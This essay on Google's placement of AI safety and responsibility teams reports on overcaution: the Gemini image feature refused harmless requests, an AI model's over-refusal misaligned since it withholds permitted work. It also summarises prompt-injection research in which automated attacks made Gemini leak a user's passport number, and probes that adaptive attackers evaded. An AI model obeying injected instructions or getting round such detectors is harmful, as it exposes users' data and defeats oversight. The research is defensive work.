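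Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, first built automated attacks on Gemini 2.0. With no defences in place, at least one of their three main methods succeeded on more than 70 percent of test examples in every setting, and a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to create. The researchers then made training data for Gemini 2.5 in three steps:

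1. They wrote a large variety of conversations in which the model used tools such as email and held made-up private information.
2. They inserted thousands of attacks that had worked.
3. They generated answers in which the model ignored the attack and did what the user had asked, and filtered out any bad ones.

Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also trained it against attacks with reinforcement learning. The researchers then ran new attacks on the trained model, letting each method adapt to it. Two of the methods, TAP and Actor Critic, write instructions in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds strings of random text. The table shows the share of attempts in which Shi and colleagues got the model to send a user's passport number through an email or a calendar event.

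| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall is about 47 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 still matched other top models on a public leaderboard, so the training did not noticeably make it less useful. But the researchers had left the calendar tool out of the training data to test whether the training's effect would generalize, and against TAP it barely did. The model resisted older attacks much better. A set designed for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92 percent of the time on that model but only 18 percent on Gemini 2.5. The researchers wrote that they would have overestimated the new model's security if they had tested only the older attacks.

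The researchers also tried adding a warning after the outside text, telling the model not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, this cut TAP's success rate to 10.8 percent on Gemini 2.0, which had no special training, and to 6.2 percent on Gemini 2.5. In the hardest test, a few sentences in the prompt reduced the attack's success far more than the training did, and a safety team could write them without sitting beside the model builders. However, the warning is awkward to use in a real product because users sometimes want an assistant to share their data with someone they trust.

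Outsiders could also have found the weakness, since some of the attacks need only the model's answers, but they could not have trained Gemini 2.5 to resist it. The example therefore supports the claim that working beside the model builders helps safety teams fix problems sooner, though this fix was only partial. All these tests covered only the model itself, and the public version of Gemini has further safeguards.

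### Detectors inside Gemini

Conmy's engineering work helped prepare for another change to Gemini, meant to catch people who try to use it for cyberattacks. One way to catch them is to have a second language model read every request, but this can double the cost of running the service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that uses probes. A probe is a small program that reads the internal activity Gemini already produces as it processes a request and estimates whether the request is harmful.

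Existing probes worked badly on long inputs. Many average a score over the whole text, so a short harmful passage in a very long document barely changes the result. Training on long documents would have cost more than ten times as much. The researchers instead designed probes that use the highest-scoring parts of the text, so harmless pages around a harmful passage do not hide it.

Their best probes were about as accurate as using Gemini 2.5 Flash to check requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also combined the two methods, using the probe's result when it was clear and sending the uncertain cases, about 8 percent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google then put probes for detecting cyberattacks into the public versions of Gemini.

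Kramár and colleagues measured accuracy on test data, not how many real attacks the probes have stopped. They also found that their methods did little against attackers who kept adjusting their prompts to get past the detector. This is still the stronger of the two cases for placing safety teams beside the model builders, because a probe has to run inside Google's own systems, on internal activity that Google does not show to customers.

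Being in the same unit helped, but Shah and Farquhar give some of the credit to the Frontier Safety Framework, which prompted Google to start on protections well before it needed them. The early start was especially useful for the probes, because they affected so many parts of Google's infrastructure. A written rule that applies across divisions might have had some of the same effect wherever the researchers worked.

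Sitting beside the engineers also does not guarantee that safety researchers will work on current models. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, admitted that their focus on future systems had probably made them late to useful work on present ones. Their team had been in the same unit as the Gemini engineers for three years. Shah and Farquhar's July summary describes the team's newer work with those engineers but does not measure its effect on a released model.

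### Deadlines inside Google DeepMind

Critics of this arrangement worry that safety researchers may learn to raise only some of the problems they find, even if nobody orders a cover-up. When a researcher finds a problem just before a launch, the executive who has to approve a delay is also responsible for the launch date, and the researcher's own manager may work for that executive.

Google DeepMind was under heavy pressure in 2026. Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May and promised to release it in June, but missed that target and another in mid-July. The model was still in testing in August, and Nolan counted three missed deadlines. One engineer told her of working 60-hour weeks for a long time because there was so much to do, and said that people burn out when managers treat every week as "crunch time". Google replied that AI was intensely competitive and pointed to researchers who had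 publicly said they were excited about their work.

Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic had released much stronger models, and several leading researchers had left Google for competitors, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Google also had a lot of money at stake, having pledged to spend as much as $205 billion in 2026 to support its AI plans, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

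None of this proves that deadlines weakened safety work. Nolan spoke to three current engineers and a former employee, did not identify any of them as safety staff, and did not report that anyone had cut a safety test short. The engineers mostly blamed the delays on Google's neglect of coding ability, and a delay can give testers more time.

A memo from early 2025 is more relevant because it was partly about safety measures. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told the Gemini staff that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity, Fortune reported. He also told them to stop "building nanny products" and complained that Google's AI products were "overrun with filters", according to PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks*. Shah described filters as the easiest protection to change after training. Brin may have been right about some of them, since a chatbot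 that refuses harmless questions is a worse product and not obviously safer. But a safety researcher who proposed a new filter that spring would have known that the co-founder thought Google's products already had too many.

Product managers make this trade-off regularly. In Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* (2026), Doshi, a product vice president at Google DeepMind, described a range from refusing a question, through a nuanced answer, to one that "maybe goes too far". Her teams also tested the safety of AI agents and checked for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. It is reasonable to worry if the people who choose a point on that range also have to meet a release date.

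Shah conceded part of this in his 2025 recruiting post. He wrote that it was "obviously true to at least some degree" that urgent matters pushed AGI safety aside, and that not everyone with a say at Google took it seriously. He thought the open question was how bad the effects were.

The prompt injection and probe cases don't show whether safety researchers can win approval for a change that hurts the product, because neither fix required the model builders to give up much. The injection training left Gemini's general abilities intact, and the probes cost almost nothing to run. Both fit Shah's advice to propose changes that won't hurt other requirements. A better test would be a safety change that made Gemini noticeably worse at something customers pay for, or delayed it by a month. There is no well-documented example of Google DeepMind's safety researchers winning an argument over such a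 change, but companies rarely publicize these disputes.

### Influence from inside

Defenders of placing safety teams beside the model builders reply that safety staff gain influence by working with the engineers every day. Shah told Wiblin that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force" in the technical work developers actually do to make AI safe. He runs one, so he is likely to think so, but outsiders can't easily match what his colleagues did with the probes. His team also persuaded many other parts of Google to accept the Frontier Safety Framework, and he cited this as evidence that people outside the team took its concerns seriously. The 2025 post about Conmy's work told applicants that the team's leaders would choose projects for their value to AGI safety, not commercial reasons.

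This influence seems to be strongest on technical matters. Researchers who can change how Gemini handles a malicious email may still have no say over which governments use it. Alex Turner argued inside the company for months against the Pentagon deal but could not stop it. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he wrote that Google's contract restrictions were even weaker than OpenAI's and that he could not stay in good conscience.

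The AI Responsibility team had reason to value its place in the laboratory. Its head, Helen King, also co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal group that in 2025 reviewed Google DeepMind's projects and advised its research and product teams. Blueprint for Free Speech reported that some team members feared they would find it harder to ask the right research questions once they were in Global Affairs. DIGITIMES reported concern inside the company that the team would also be less able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models.

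Some of the team's members worried that they would lose independence by leaving the model builders, and they asked to stay even though they had worked under the model builders' deadlines. Employees often dislike reorganizations, so this is only modest evidence that the deadlines were not the main threat to the team's independence.

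## The case for one company-wide responsibility function

When Google split RESIN in January 2024 and moved the AI Responsibility team in 2026, it said it wanted to group people who did similar work, though this could leave them further from the engineers who train the models. Google had already given a similar reason in its 2022 update, when it wrote that it had put RESIN in the compliance office for "more centralized governance" across the company.

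Google uses the same family of models, Gemini, in Search, Android phones, its cloud service and the Gemini app, but Google DeepMind runs only the app. A safety team in Google DeepMind can help change the model, but it can't tell the head of Search what to check before a launch. A central team with the chief executive's backing can demand the same checks from every division. It also sees cases from every division, so it can use one product's bad launch to write a rule for the others.

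### Harms that depend on the product

Some harms come less from the model than from what a product lets it do. Personal Intelligence, for instance, lets Gemini draw on a user's own data. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the same controls for it in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the conversational part of Search. Users choose whether to connect a new data source, can hold conversations without personalization, and can have their activity deleted automatically. The app and Search are in different divisions. If each division wrote its own rules, a person could have good privacy protection in one product and poor protection in the other, even with the same model reading the same data. The divisions could agree on common rules themselves, but someone would first have to notice the difference and persuade both to fix it.

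Hidden instructions in web pages and emails are another example. Training Gemini 2.5 to ignore them worked only partly, so Google added protections outside the model when it let Gemini carry out tasks in the Chrome browser. A second AI model checks each action the agent proposes and can veto any that does not match what the user wanted. Google also restricts the agent to data related to its task, and a person has to confirm payments, social media posts and any use of login details. Other Google products with web-browsing agents will need much the same protections, and a company-wide team is well placed to insist on them.

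Another argument for a company-wide function is Google's experience with abuse. Laurie Richardson, the head of Trust and Safety, wrote in the foreword to the 2026 report that Google had combined "25 years of user trust insights" with automated attacks on its own systems. Google did spend years fighting phishing and other abuse before it had a chatbot, so the slogan has some basis, and many people who misuse chatbots want the same things earlier scammers wanted. Google also watches for misuse after launch by looking at usage logs, user feedback and social media. Researchers who study a model before release don't get that information unless someone passes it on.

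Google also has a Content Adversarial Red Team, whose members imitate malicious users to find problems in its products that standard tests miss. The team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and AI agents. Google could have run that many exercises without fixing much. Still, a team that has run hundreds of them should be quicker to spot a familiar weakness in a new system.

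### Gemini's images of people

The best-known failure of Google's launch process happened in a product rather than in the laboratory. In early February 2024, Google let users of the Gemini app generate pictures, including pictures of people. Users soon found that it put people of the wrong ethnicity into historical scenes. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. The feature also often refused to draw white people, and conservative commentators and others accused Google of anti-white bias, according to Michigan Public (2024).

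Google stopped the Gemini app from generating images of people about three weeks after the launch. Raghavan (2024), who ran the division that then included the app, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature, which used the image model Imagen 2, to show a range of people, because users around the world might ask for a picture of football players or someone walking a dog. But the tuning made no exception for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as a picture of a particular historical group. The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and treated harmless requests as sensitive.

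The first cause looks like an overcorrection. In 2022, Google withheld the original Imagen from the public partly because it was biased towards lighter skin. In 2024, Google released a feature it had tuned to avoid this kind of bias, and the tuning produced the opposite bias.

Bloomberg's sources said that Google allowed the feature to generate images of people only after multiple internal reviews, but did not test "all the ways that the feature might deliver unexpected results" (relayed in SiliconANGLE, 2024). No company could test them all, but people obviously ask image generators for historical scenes, and a tester who had tried a few dozen would probably have found the problem in an afternoon.

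The refusals are harder to catch. Testers who look for violent, sexual or bigoted pictures normally count a refusal as a success, so a model that refuses too much can score well. If the model became more cautious over time, as Raghavan wrote, reviewers who approved an early version may never have seen the behaviour users complained about. Google needed to test harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and to repeat the tests when the model changed.

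On the whole, the episode supports the argument for a central function. Raghavan stressed that the app was separate from Google's underlying models and from Search. The fault was in how a product team had tuned one feature. Researchers in Google DeepMind had no authority over that team, which did not join their unit until October. The finished product needed testing, and a company-wide team could have required that before launch.

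However, Google already had a central reviewer. RESIN had been in Global Affairs since 2022, and in 2023 it reviewed more than 500 projects, including Bard, as the Gemini app was then called, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Google split the team up only weeks before the image feature came out. It is not publicly known whether RESIN reviewed that feature. If it did, a central team missed the problem or was overruled. If it did not, that is probably because most teams at Google did not have to consult it. Central reviewers are of limited use when product teams can launch without them, and the split may also have disrupted RESIN's work just before the launch.

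### Launch requirements after the failure

Pichai told staff on 27 February that some of Gemini's answers had offended users and shown bias, which he called "completely unacceptable". Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* reproduces his memo, in which he promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process, and more thorough evaluations and red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses). Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the app could generate images of people again.

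Pichai announced the transfers in April and wrote that Google was standardising launch requirements for AI features and spending more on red-teaming. He said broader evaluations would help make answers accurate and responsive to what users ask. He did not publish the requirements, so it is unclear whether they would have caught the image failure. But requirements for every AI feature at least address RESIN's weakness, because a product team cannot avoid them by not asking for advice.

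A year later, Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2025) described a process with set requirements for both models and applications, help for teams that had to reduce a risk, and reviews by senior leaders. The 2026 report has more detail. Launch review at Google then had two main parts:

- **Models:** Google DeepMind's own Launch Review forum approves the release of a model.
- **Applications:** products that use the model go through a company-wide launch system, reviews by a central group of risk experts, and several forums for particular kinds of application.

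Before either kind of launch, Google tests the system against its policies on subjects such as child safety, sexual content and medical information. If the results are poor, engineers can retrain the model, add filters or change the model's standing instructions in the product. Google may also release a product in stages to allow time to check other languages and regions. It applies stricter protections for users under 18. A separate AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, advises on long-term risks but does not approve individual launches.

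By February 2026 Google had a compromise between the two views. The laboratory approved its own models, and central experts reviewed the many products that used them. This division makes sense if most faults show up in either the model or the product alone. It works less well for a fault like the one in the image feature, where a model behaves acceptably in general but badly after a product team adjusts it. The central reviewers then need to know a lot about the model, but the engineers who know it best work elsewhere.

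Google published this account six months before it announced the transfer to Global Affairs, and it has not explained how the transfer changes the process. If the Launch Review forum still approves models, the AI Responsibility team now has to bring its results to a division it has left.

### Google's assurances in 2026

Google defended the transfer in a statement to the Wall Street Journal, quoted by Blueprint for Free Speech. It said that many teams across the company worked on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". The statement gives no example of something the teams could not do while they were apart, and "inform" implies that they would be consulted, but not that they could stop a launch.

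The teams were already cooperating before the move. Google's head of Trust and Safety and Google DeepMind's head of responsibility jointly presented the company's yearly account in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). Croak and Gennai, from two other divisions, did the same in 2023. A joint blog post is easy to arrange, and the two teams may have duplicated tests or disagreed about standards without outsiders knowing. But Google has not disclosed any failure caused by keeping them apart.

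Helen King also gave assurances about the team's remit, staff numbers, computing power, access to Google DeepMind and ability to publish after the move. If Google honours all of them, the transfer would harm the team much less than critics fear, because the team would do the same work with the same resources and only its top managers would change.

Access is the most important of these and the hardest to promise. Google can guarantee that a tester in Global Affairs may log in to an unreleased version of Gemini, but it is much harder to guarantee that a Gemini engineer will mention over lunch that the new version behaves oddly on medical questions. Staff numbers and computing power depend on later budgets, which the team's new managers will influence more than King's assurances will, and King may not be one of those managers. Outsiders can most easily check the promise about publication, by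 watching whether the team continues to publish research on subjects such as the psychological effects of chatbots and whether any of it embarrasses Google.

### Job cuts and distance from the models

Google's record with its existing central team, Trust and Safety, is a reason for doubt. Google cut jobs there in early 2024, while the team's workload was growing. At the time, it was moving about 90 percent of RESIN into Trust and Safety. RESIN had only about 30 people and completed 500 reviews in 2023, or roughly 17 per person, and Google told employees that this work would continue. In the same weeks as the job cuts, Pichai wrote that Google's teams were working "around the clock" to repair Gemini.

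The cuts may have fallen on people who did not work on AI. Pichai wrote in April that Google was investing more in AI testing within Trust and Safety, which it could do while shrinking other parts of the team. Google could cut a laboratory's safety staff just as easily, so job cuts are not an argument against central teams as such. But a shortage does more damage in a central team. When one group must review every product, having too few reviewers either delays launches or shortens reviews, and a company in a hurry will usually choose shorter reviews.

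Central staff may also know a new model less well, as members of the AI Responsibility team warned their managers, according to Shopifreaks. Google could answer that central reviewers can run many tests without knowing how engineers trained a model. Anyone who typed the right request could see the Gemini image failure, for example. But knowing about the training helps reviewers decide what to test. A reviewer who knows that engineers have just tuned a model to show more variety in pictures of people will think to request pictures of Vikings.

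### Whether Google's reasons are consistent

In August 2026 Google said it would move a responsibility team out of Google DeepMind to be near other responsibility teams. In outline, this looks like a reversal of its April 2024 decision to move responsibility researchers into Google DeepMind to be near the models.

The two decisions are consistent if Google sorts people by what they do, placing those who change models beside the engineers and those who judge models and products in a central team. Changing models includes studying how to train them and building protections into them, while judging includes testing, setting rules and studying effects on users. Pichai's 2024 memo fits this reading well, because in it he sent researchers to the laboratory and described the central team's work as testing. The 2026 transfer mostly fits too. The AI Responsibility team tested models and studied users,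 while the AGI safety researchers, who develop training methods and put probes into Gemini, appear to have stayed.

Google has not stated this principle, and it has two problems. Pichai wanted the researchers close by while engineers were still developing a model, and testing a half-finished model is surely part of that work. Google also left a team of testers in the laboratory for more than two years after the memo, which was slow if testers belonged at the centre all along.

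Both transfers may simply have followed from larger reorganisations, with the arguments about safety added afterwards. Blueprint for Free Speech describes the transfer to Trust and Safety as part of a broader integration of DeepMind into the rest of Google. A company absorbing a once separate laboratory will tend to merge duplicate departments, and Google already had a responsibility department in Trust and Safety. In 2024 Google was concentrating its model builders in one unit, and the Responsible AI teams went with them. If this explanation is right, the arguments about safety could still be sound, but Google's choices would be poor evidence for either of them.

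## The case for review that neither the lab nor the policy division controls

Since April 2024, Google's main responsibility teams have worked under either the head of Google DeepMind, who has to get Gemini released, or the president of Global Affairs, who has to defend Google before governments. Critics think neither should be in charge of the people who check models, because they believe a reviewer should not answer to anyone who profits from a model's release or lobbies for the company that built it.

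### Two conflicts of interest

Suppose that two weeks before a release, testers find that a new version of Gemini gives a beginner some useful help with a chemical weapon. The result is ambiguous, and more testing would take a month. An executive at Google DeepMind who has already missed three deadlines has more reason than the policy division to hurry the review, and will be tempted to decide that the help is too minor to delay the release. The president of Global Affairs has no release date to meet and might welcome a delay, since he would have to deal with any scandal. But his policy division has more reason than the laboratory to keep the result quiet, because a written record could turn up in a lawsuit and publication could help legislators argue for a law that Google opposes.

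Research could be discouraged without either executive ordering a cover-up, because managers decide which studies get money next year and who gets promoted. A team that wants to study whether chatbots make users psychologically dependent might find that each proposal needs another round of comments from the lawyers, and after a few rounds decide to propose something else.

Google's interests often coincide with the public's. If Gemini helped someone make a weapon, it would be a disaster for Google too, so any competent executive would want to prevent it. The critics' argument is stronger for harms that are slow, hard to trace to one company and borne mostly by other people. Psychological dependence on chatbots fits that description much better than the Gemini image failure, which users noticed within weeks and Google had strong reasons to fix.

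This is an argument about incentives. Nobody has publicly shown that either division suppressed a test result after the 2024 moves.

### What staff feared and what happened

When Google split RESIN in January 2024, employees questioned whether the company could still meet its goal of developing AI responsibly, according to Digital Watch. Google gave few details about how it would keep reviewing projects against its AI Principles. Jen Gennai suddenly left her post as the team's head. *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* (Chen, 2024) also lists Sara Tangdall among the influential members who left that month. Only about three people stayed in RESIN.

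Three people could not have kept reviewing 500 projects a year, so the old team lost most of its capacity. But the colleagues who had moved to Trust and Safety could have done the same reviews there. Reports from that time do not show that Google reviewed fewer projects afterwards or approved riskier ones.

Shopifreaks reported that in August 2026, members of the AI Responsibility team told their managers that they would lose independence and see less of the Gemini teams' work after moving to Global Affairs. These were predictions, since the reports came out before the move planned for September.

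The fears about independence and access call for different remedies. If the team reported to a committee of Alphabet's board, it would be more independent of both divisions but no closer to the Gemini engineers. If it stayed in Google DeepMind, it could still see the engineers' work, but its boss would be someone who needs Gemini released.

If the fears about the transfer come true, outsiders may not hear about it. Wilkins (2026) reported in November, in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, that DeepMind employees in London were increasingly frustrated by legally binding limits on what they could say. A lack of public complaints since September is therefore weak evidence that the transfer has gone well.

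### Three lines of defence

Banks have a similar problem. A trader makes money by taking risks, and the bank needs someone to check those risks whose pay and promotion do not depend on the trader's profits. Many banks divide the work under a model known as the three lines of defence. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how AI companies could use it. He was then a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. The three lines are:

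- **Builders** develop the product and manage its risks from day to day. At an AI company they might train a model on safer examples or restrict who can use it, and their managers are responsible for the outcome.
- **Risk oversight** gives the builders expertise they lack, for example in law or in measuring fairness. Its staff also monitor and challenge the way builders handle risk, but they are still part of management.
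- **Internal audit** checks whether the builders and the risk oversight staff are doing their jobs. It is independent of management and reports to the board of directors, usually through an audit committee made up mainly of non-executive directors.

Non-executive directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they are supposed to supervise. Internal auditors give them a source inside the company that does not depend on those executives. This matters because a board can do things a safety researcher cannot, such as replace a chief executive who keeps putting profit before safety or block a partnership with the military.

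Schuett wrote before the 2023 merger and did not classify Google's teams. His definitions fit them roughly as follows, though several teams did more than one kind of work.

| Move | Team | Role before | Role after |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Brain team | Builders | Builders |
| April 2023 | Responsible AI teams | Risk oversight, as advisers, under an executive who also managed builders | Risk oversight, as advisers, in a different division from the main builders |
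| January 2024 | RESIN | Risk oversight, in the compliance office | Risk oversight, mostly in Trust and Safety |
| February 2024 | DeepMind's alignment teams | Mainly builders, doing safety research | Builders, with some risk oversight through tests for dangerous abilities |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams | Risk oversight, as advisers, outside the builders' division | Probably a mixture of building and risk oversight, under the head of the builders |
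| October 2024 | Gemini app team | Builders | Builders |
| September 2026 (planned) | AI Responsibility team | Risk oversight, under the head of the builders | Risk oversight, under the head of legal work and lobbying |

Trust and Safety staff act as builders when they remove abuse from a Google service and as risk overseers when they test another team's product. The AGI safety researchers appear to have kept a mix of both roles in 2026.

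None of these moves put a team into internal audit. Alphabet has an internal audit department, but Schuett found that such departments at big technology companies often neglect AI's risks to society. He recommended adding AI specialists to them rather than starting a separate department. Senior managers sit on Google's AGI Futures Council, so it is not independent enough to fill the role of internal audit.

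Google can partly defend its 2026 transfer of the AI Responsibility team to Global Affairs by citing the three lines model. Companies commonly put risk oversight in legal and compliance departments, and Global Affairs contains both. A known weakness of the model is that overseers who work too closely with the people making money can adopt their appetite for risk. Moving the team out of the laboratory should reduce that danger.

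But overseers also fail when they lack the skill to challenge the builders, or when they don't realise that they see only what the builders choose to show them. Distance from the Gemini engineers could make both problems worse. The critics' main complaint is that the overseers' top manager runs the company's lobbying, a situation Schuett doesn't discuss. He advises AI companies against giving risk oversight to their technical safety, ethics and policy teams, because these teams rarely consider themselves responsible for managing risk.

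Schuett could not find any high-quality study of whether the model reduces harm, although many organisations use it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 percent of those familiar with the model said that their organisation used it. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. In a survey of audit chiefs at 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Perceived risk is a weak measure, however, because a manager who has just passed an audit may simply feel safer.

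The model has also failed to prevent scandals in industries that use it, although the companies involved may have applied it badly. Schuett still thinks it would help AI companies, mainly because auditors would find safety practices that seem sound but don't work. That is plausible, but his argument is theoretical. If Google adopted all three lines, its auditors could still arrive too late or side with management, as people in other industries have complained.

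### What ethics workers told researchers

A well-placed reviewer still needs other people to act on a finding. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied how this works inside technology companies. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI, including four machine learning staff without that focus. The interviewees' companies had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. The researchers also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and online seminars.

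Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for those interviews. Many refused, often because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the sample may leave out people with the worst or best stories. The researchers also changed the names of the people and companies. One of the four researchers, Andrew Smart, worked at Google Research, but the study can't show how common these problems were at Google.

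The interviewees mostly described engineers and product managers as friendly, but they had difficulty getting anyone to delay a launch. A former ethics worker, given the pseudonym Morgan, said that sometimes no vice president would support the team if it got in the way of a product. Product managers controlled the time and money for a fairness test, and their bosses judged them on launches, revenue or numbers of users. Another interviewee had interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team had to prove that a safeguard would save more money than it cost, and he never saw anyone find strong enough evidence.

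A director identified as Siva had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said small teams could not keep auditing every product, and that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

Several interviewees also complained about frequent reorganisations. The intern, called James in the study, had three bosses in three months. He could not find out what colleagues had already tried, which made it harder to avoid repeating old projects. Ali and colleagues argued that reorganisations also break up the personal relationships that ethics workers depend on. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the study discusses reorganisations only briefly and relies heavily on James, whose three-month internship was an unusual job.

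Still, the finding matters for Google because its Responsible AI teams had three senior executives in about a year. A researcher who had spent months persuading a product manager to run fairness tests might have had to start again with someone else. Critics could add that auditors who report to a board are harder to move when a product division reorganises.

The interviews also support the opposite view, that reviewers should work closely with product teams. Ethics workers got results by making friends on those teams, learning their jargon and joining projects early. When teams consulted them only after training a model, they had to scramble for fixes just before launch. One interviewee said she very rarely used the word "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. An outside auditor would find much of this harder.

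The interviewees most wanted the authority to insist on changes before a launch, along with leaders who would require early ethics reviews and pay for them. Some also wanted protection. One interviewee, called Dave, left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, because he expected to be the one who would have to raise the alarm and had no protection if he did. Others mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning. A board committee could protect someone in Dave's position from an angry product manager, which is a better argument for independence than any of the study's evidence about reorganisations.

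### DeepMind's promised ethics board

DeepMind's founders tried to put some of their work beyond Google's control long before the merger. When Google bought the laboratory in 2014, it agreed to an ethics board. According to Futurism, The Economist's magazine 1843 later reported that Demis Hassabis and his original team controlled the board, rather than Google. The companies did not announce its members, and the public never saw a decision from it.

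Even as described, this board would not have met the critics' standard. It protected DeepMind from Google, but it let the people who had built a powerful system decide whether it was safe. Schuett thinks an ethics board could do some of the work of internal audit, but only if it is independent of management.

The founders also wanted more legal autonomy for DeepMind. They thought no single company should control very powerful AI, and one idea was a structure like those nonprofit groups use. The negotiations failed after years, according to a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report and The Verge Today's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted the laboratory to make money, so the founders had little to bargain with. According to the Journal, Hassabis told staff that a board of mostly senior Google executives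 would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

After the talks failed, DeepMind's autonomy depended largely on Google's goodwill and on the standing of its leaders. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in 2026, engineers feared the "firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputed this.

*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a July 2026 commentary, describes the Pentagon deal as something Hassabis made Google promise to avoid when he sold DeepMind in 2014. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner blamed powerful people and institutions for abandoning their promises on AI ethics under pressure. The terms of the sale are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Google broke a contract, renegotiated it or never made so broad a promise. An independent reviewer with a copy of the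 agreement could at least have settled that question.

### The DeepMind Health reviewers

DeepMind once had outside reviewers who published their findings. Its health division built Streams, an app that warned hospital staff when a patient might have a serious kidney problem. To develop it, DeepMind received the records of about 1.6 million patients from the Royal Free hospital trust in London. After the arrangement caused a public outcry in 2016, DeepMind appointed the reviewers, a panel that included doctors and was chaired by Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament.

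DeepMind chose the reviewers and gave them a budget. They could question staff, commission their own research and publish a report each year. In 2018 they asked DeepMind to be clearer about how it planned to make money and about its links with Alphabet, and they warned that it might gain too much power over the health service. These subjects were awkward for a company trying to win hospitals' trust, so the panel did provide some real scrutiny.

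In November 2018 Google announced that it would take over Streams and move it into a new division, Google Health. DeepMind said it had designed the panel for a British organisation, and that this structure was unlikely to suit a global effort. The new division went ahead without the panel. Google may well have needed a different panel for a global business, but it ended the existing one just as the reviewers' question about DeepMind's links with Alphabet became most relevant.

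Journalists, not the reviewers, revealed the extent of the data sharing in 2016. In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the hospital trust had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records. DeepMind had no power to dismiss the regulator, although it could drop its own panel.

### Google's 2019 advisory council

Google tried outside advice again in March 2019. Kent Walker, then in charge of global affairs, announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to discuss hard questions about AI, such as facial recognition and fairness. It had eight members from universities, business and public life, and Google planned four meetings that year.

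The council lasted little more than a week. Thousands of employees and outside supporters signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google cancelled the council in early April, before its first meeting, and said it would look for other ways to get outside opinions.

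The council had not yet reviewed anything when Google dissolved it, so executives were not silencing reviewers who had found something embarrassing. Employees who cared about AI ethics helped bring about its end. But Google had chosen the council's members and could dissolve it with a blog post, so the council would have struggled to resist the company later. The executive responsible for Google's policy work had also been the one to announce it, which is close to the arrangement that critics objected to in 2026.

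### Whether independent reviewers could see enough

Defenders of teams inside the lab reasonably object that an independent reviewer who can't see how Google trained a model may learn very little about it. Someone with access only to the finished chatbot could not have run Google DeepMind's experiment on where Gemini's safety comes from, or built the lab's probes.

Schuett accepts that outside auditors may lack context, that companies may hide sensitive research from them, and that an audit usually covers only one moment. Auditors need authority as well as access. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 percent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that companies did not carry out.

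Critics can reply that reviewers can be independent without being outsiders. An internal auditor has a company login, and the company can adopt rules that guarantee access. Alphabet's board could entitle its auditors to see any unreleased version of Gemini and the records of earlier tests. It could also guarantee them a minimum number of days for review before each launch, require executives to answer serious findings in writing, and reserve for itself the power to fire the chief auditor. Google would still have to enforce these rules, but an auditor who was denied access could complain to the board.

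Rules work less well for unwritten knowledge. An auditor may have the right to see every test and still not know which one to ask for, so it would be a mistake to replace the safety researchers who work beside the engineers with auditors. The three lines model keeps both, so an auditor could ask the AGI safety team about its worries and then check whether anyone had acted on them. This would cost money and duplicate some work. Schuett thinks companies should accept the duplication when the risk is catastrophic, although critics of the model warn that people can feel less responsible when several teams share a job.

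Alphabet's board also has some stake in the outcome. Sergey Brin, who complained about "nanny products", sits on it, and he and co-founder Larry Page have long held a majority of the shareholder votes. Internal auditors could be independent of Google DeepMind and Global Affairs and still answer to people who profit from Gemini. Reviewers fully independent of Google would need to get their powers from the law.

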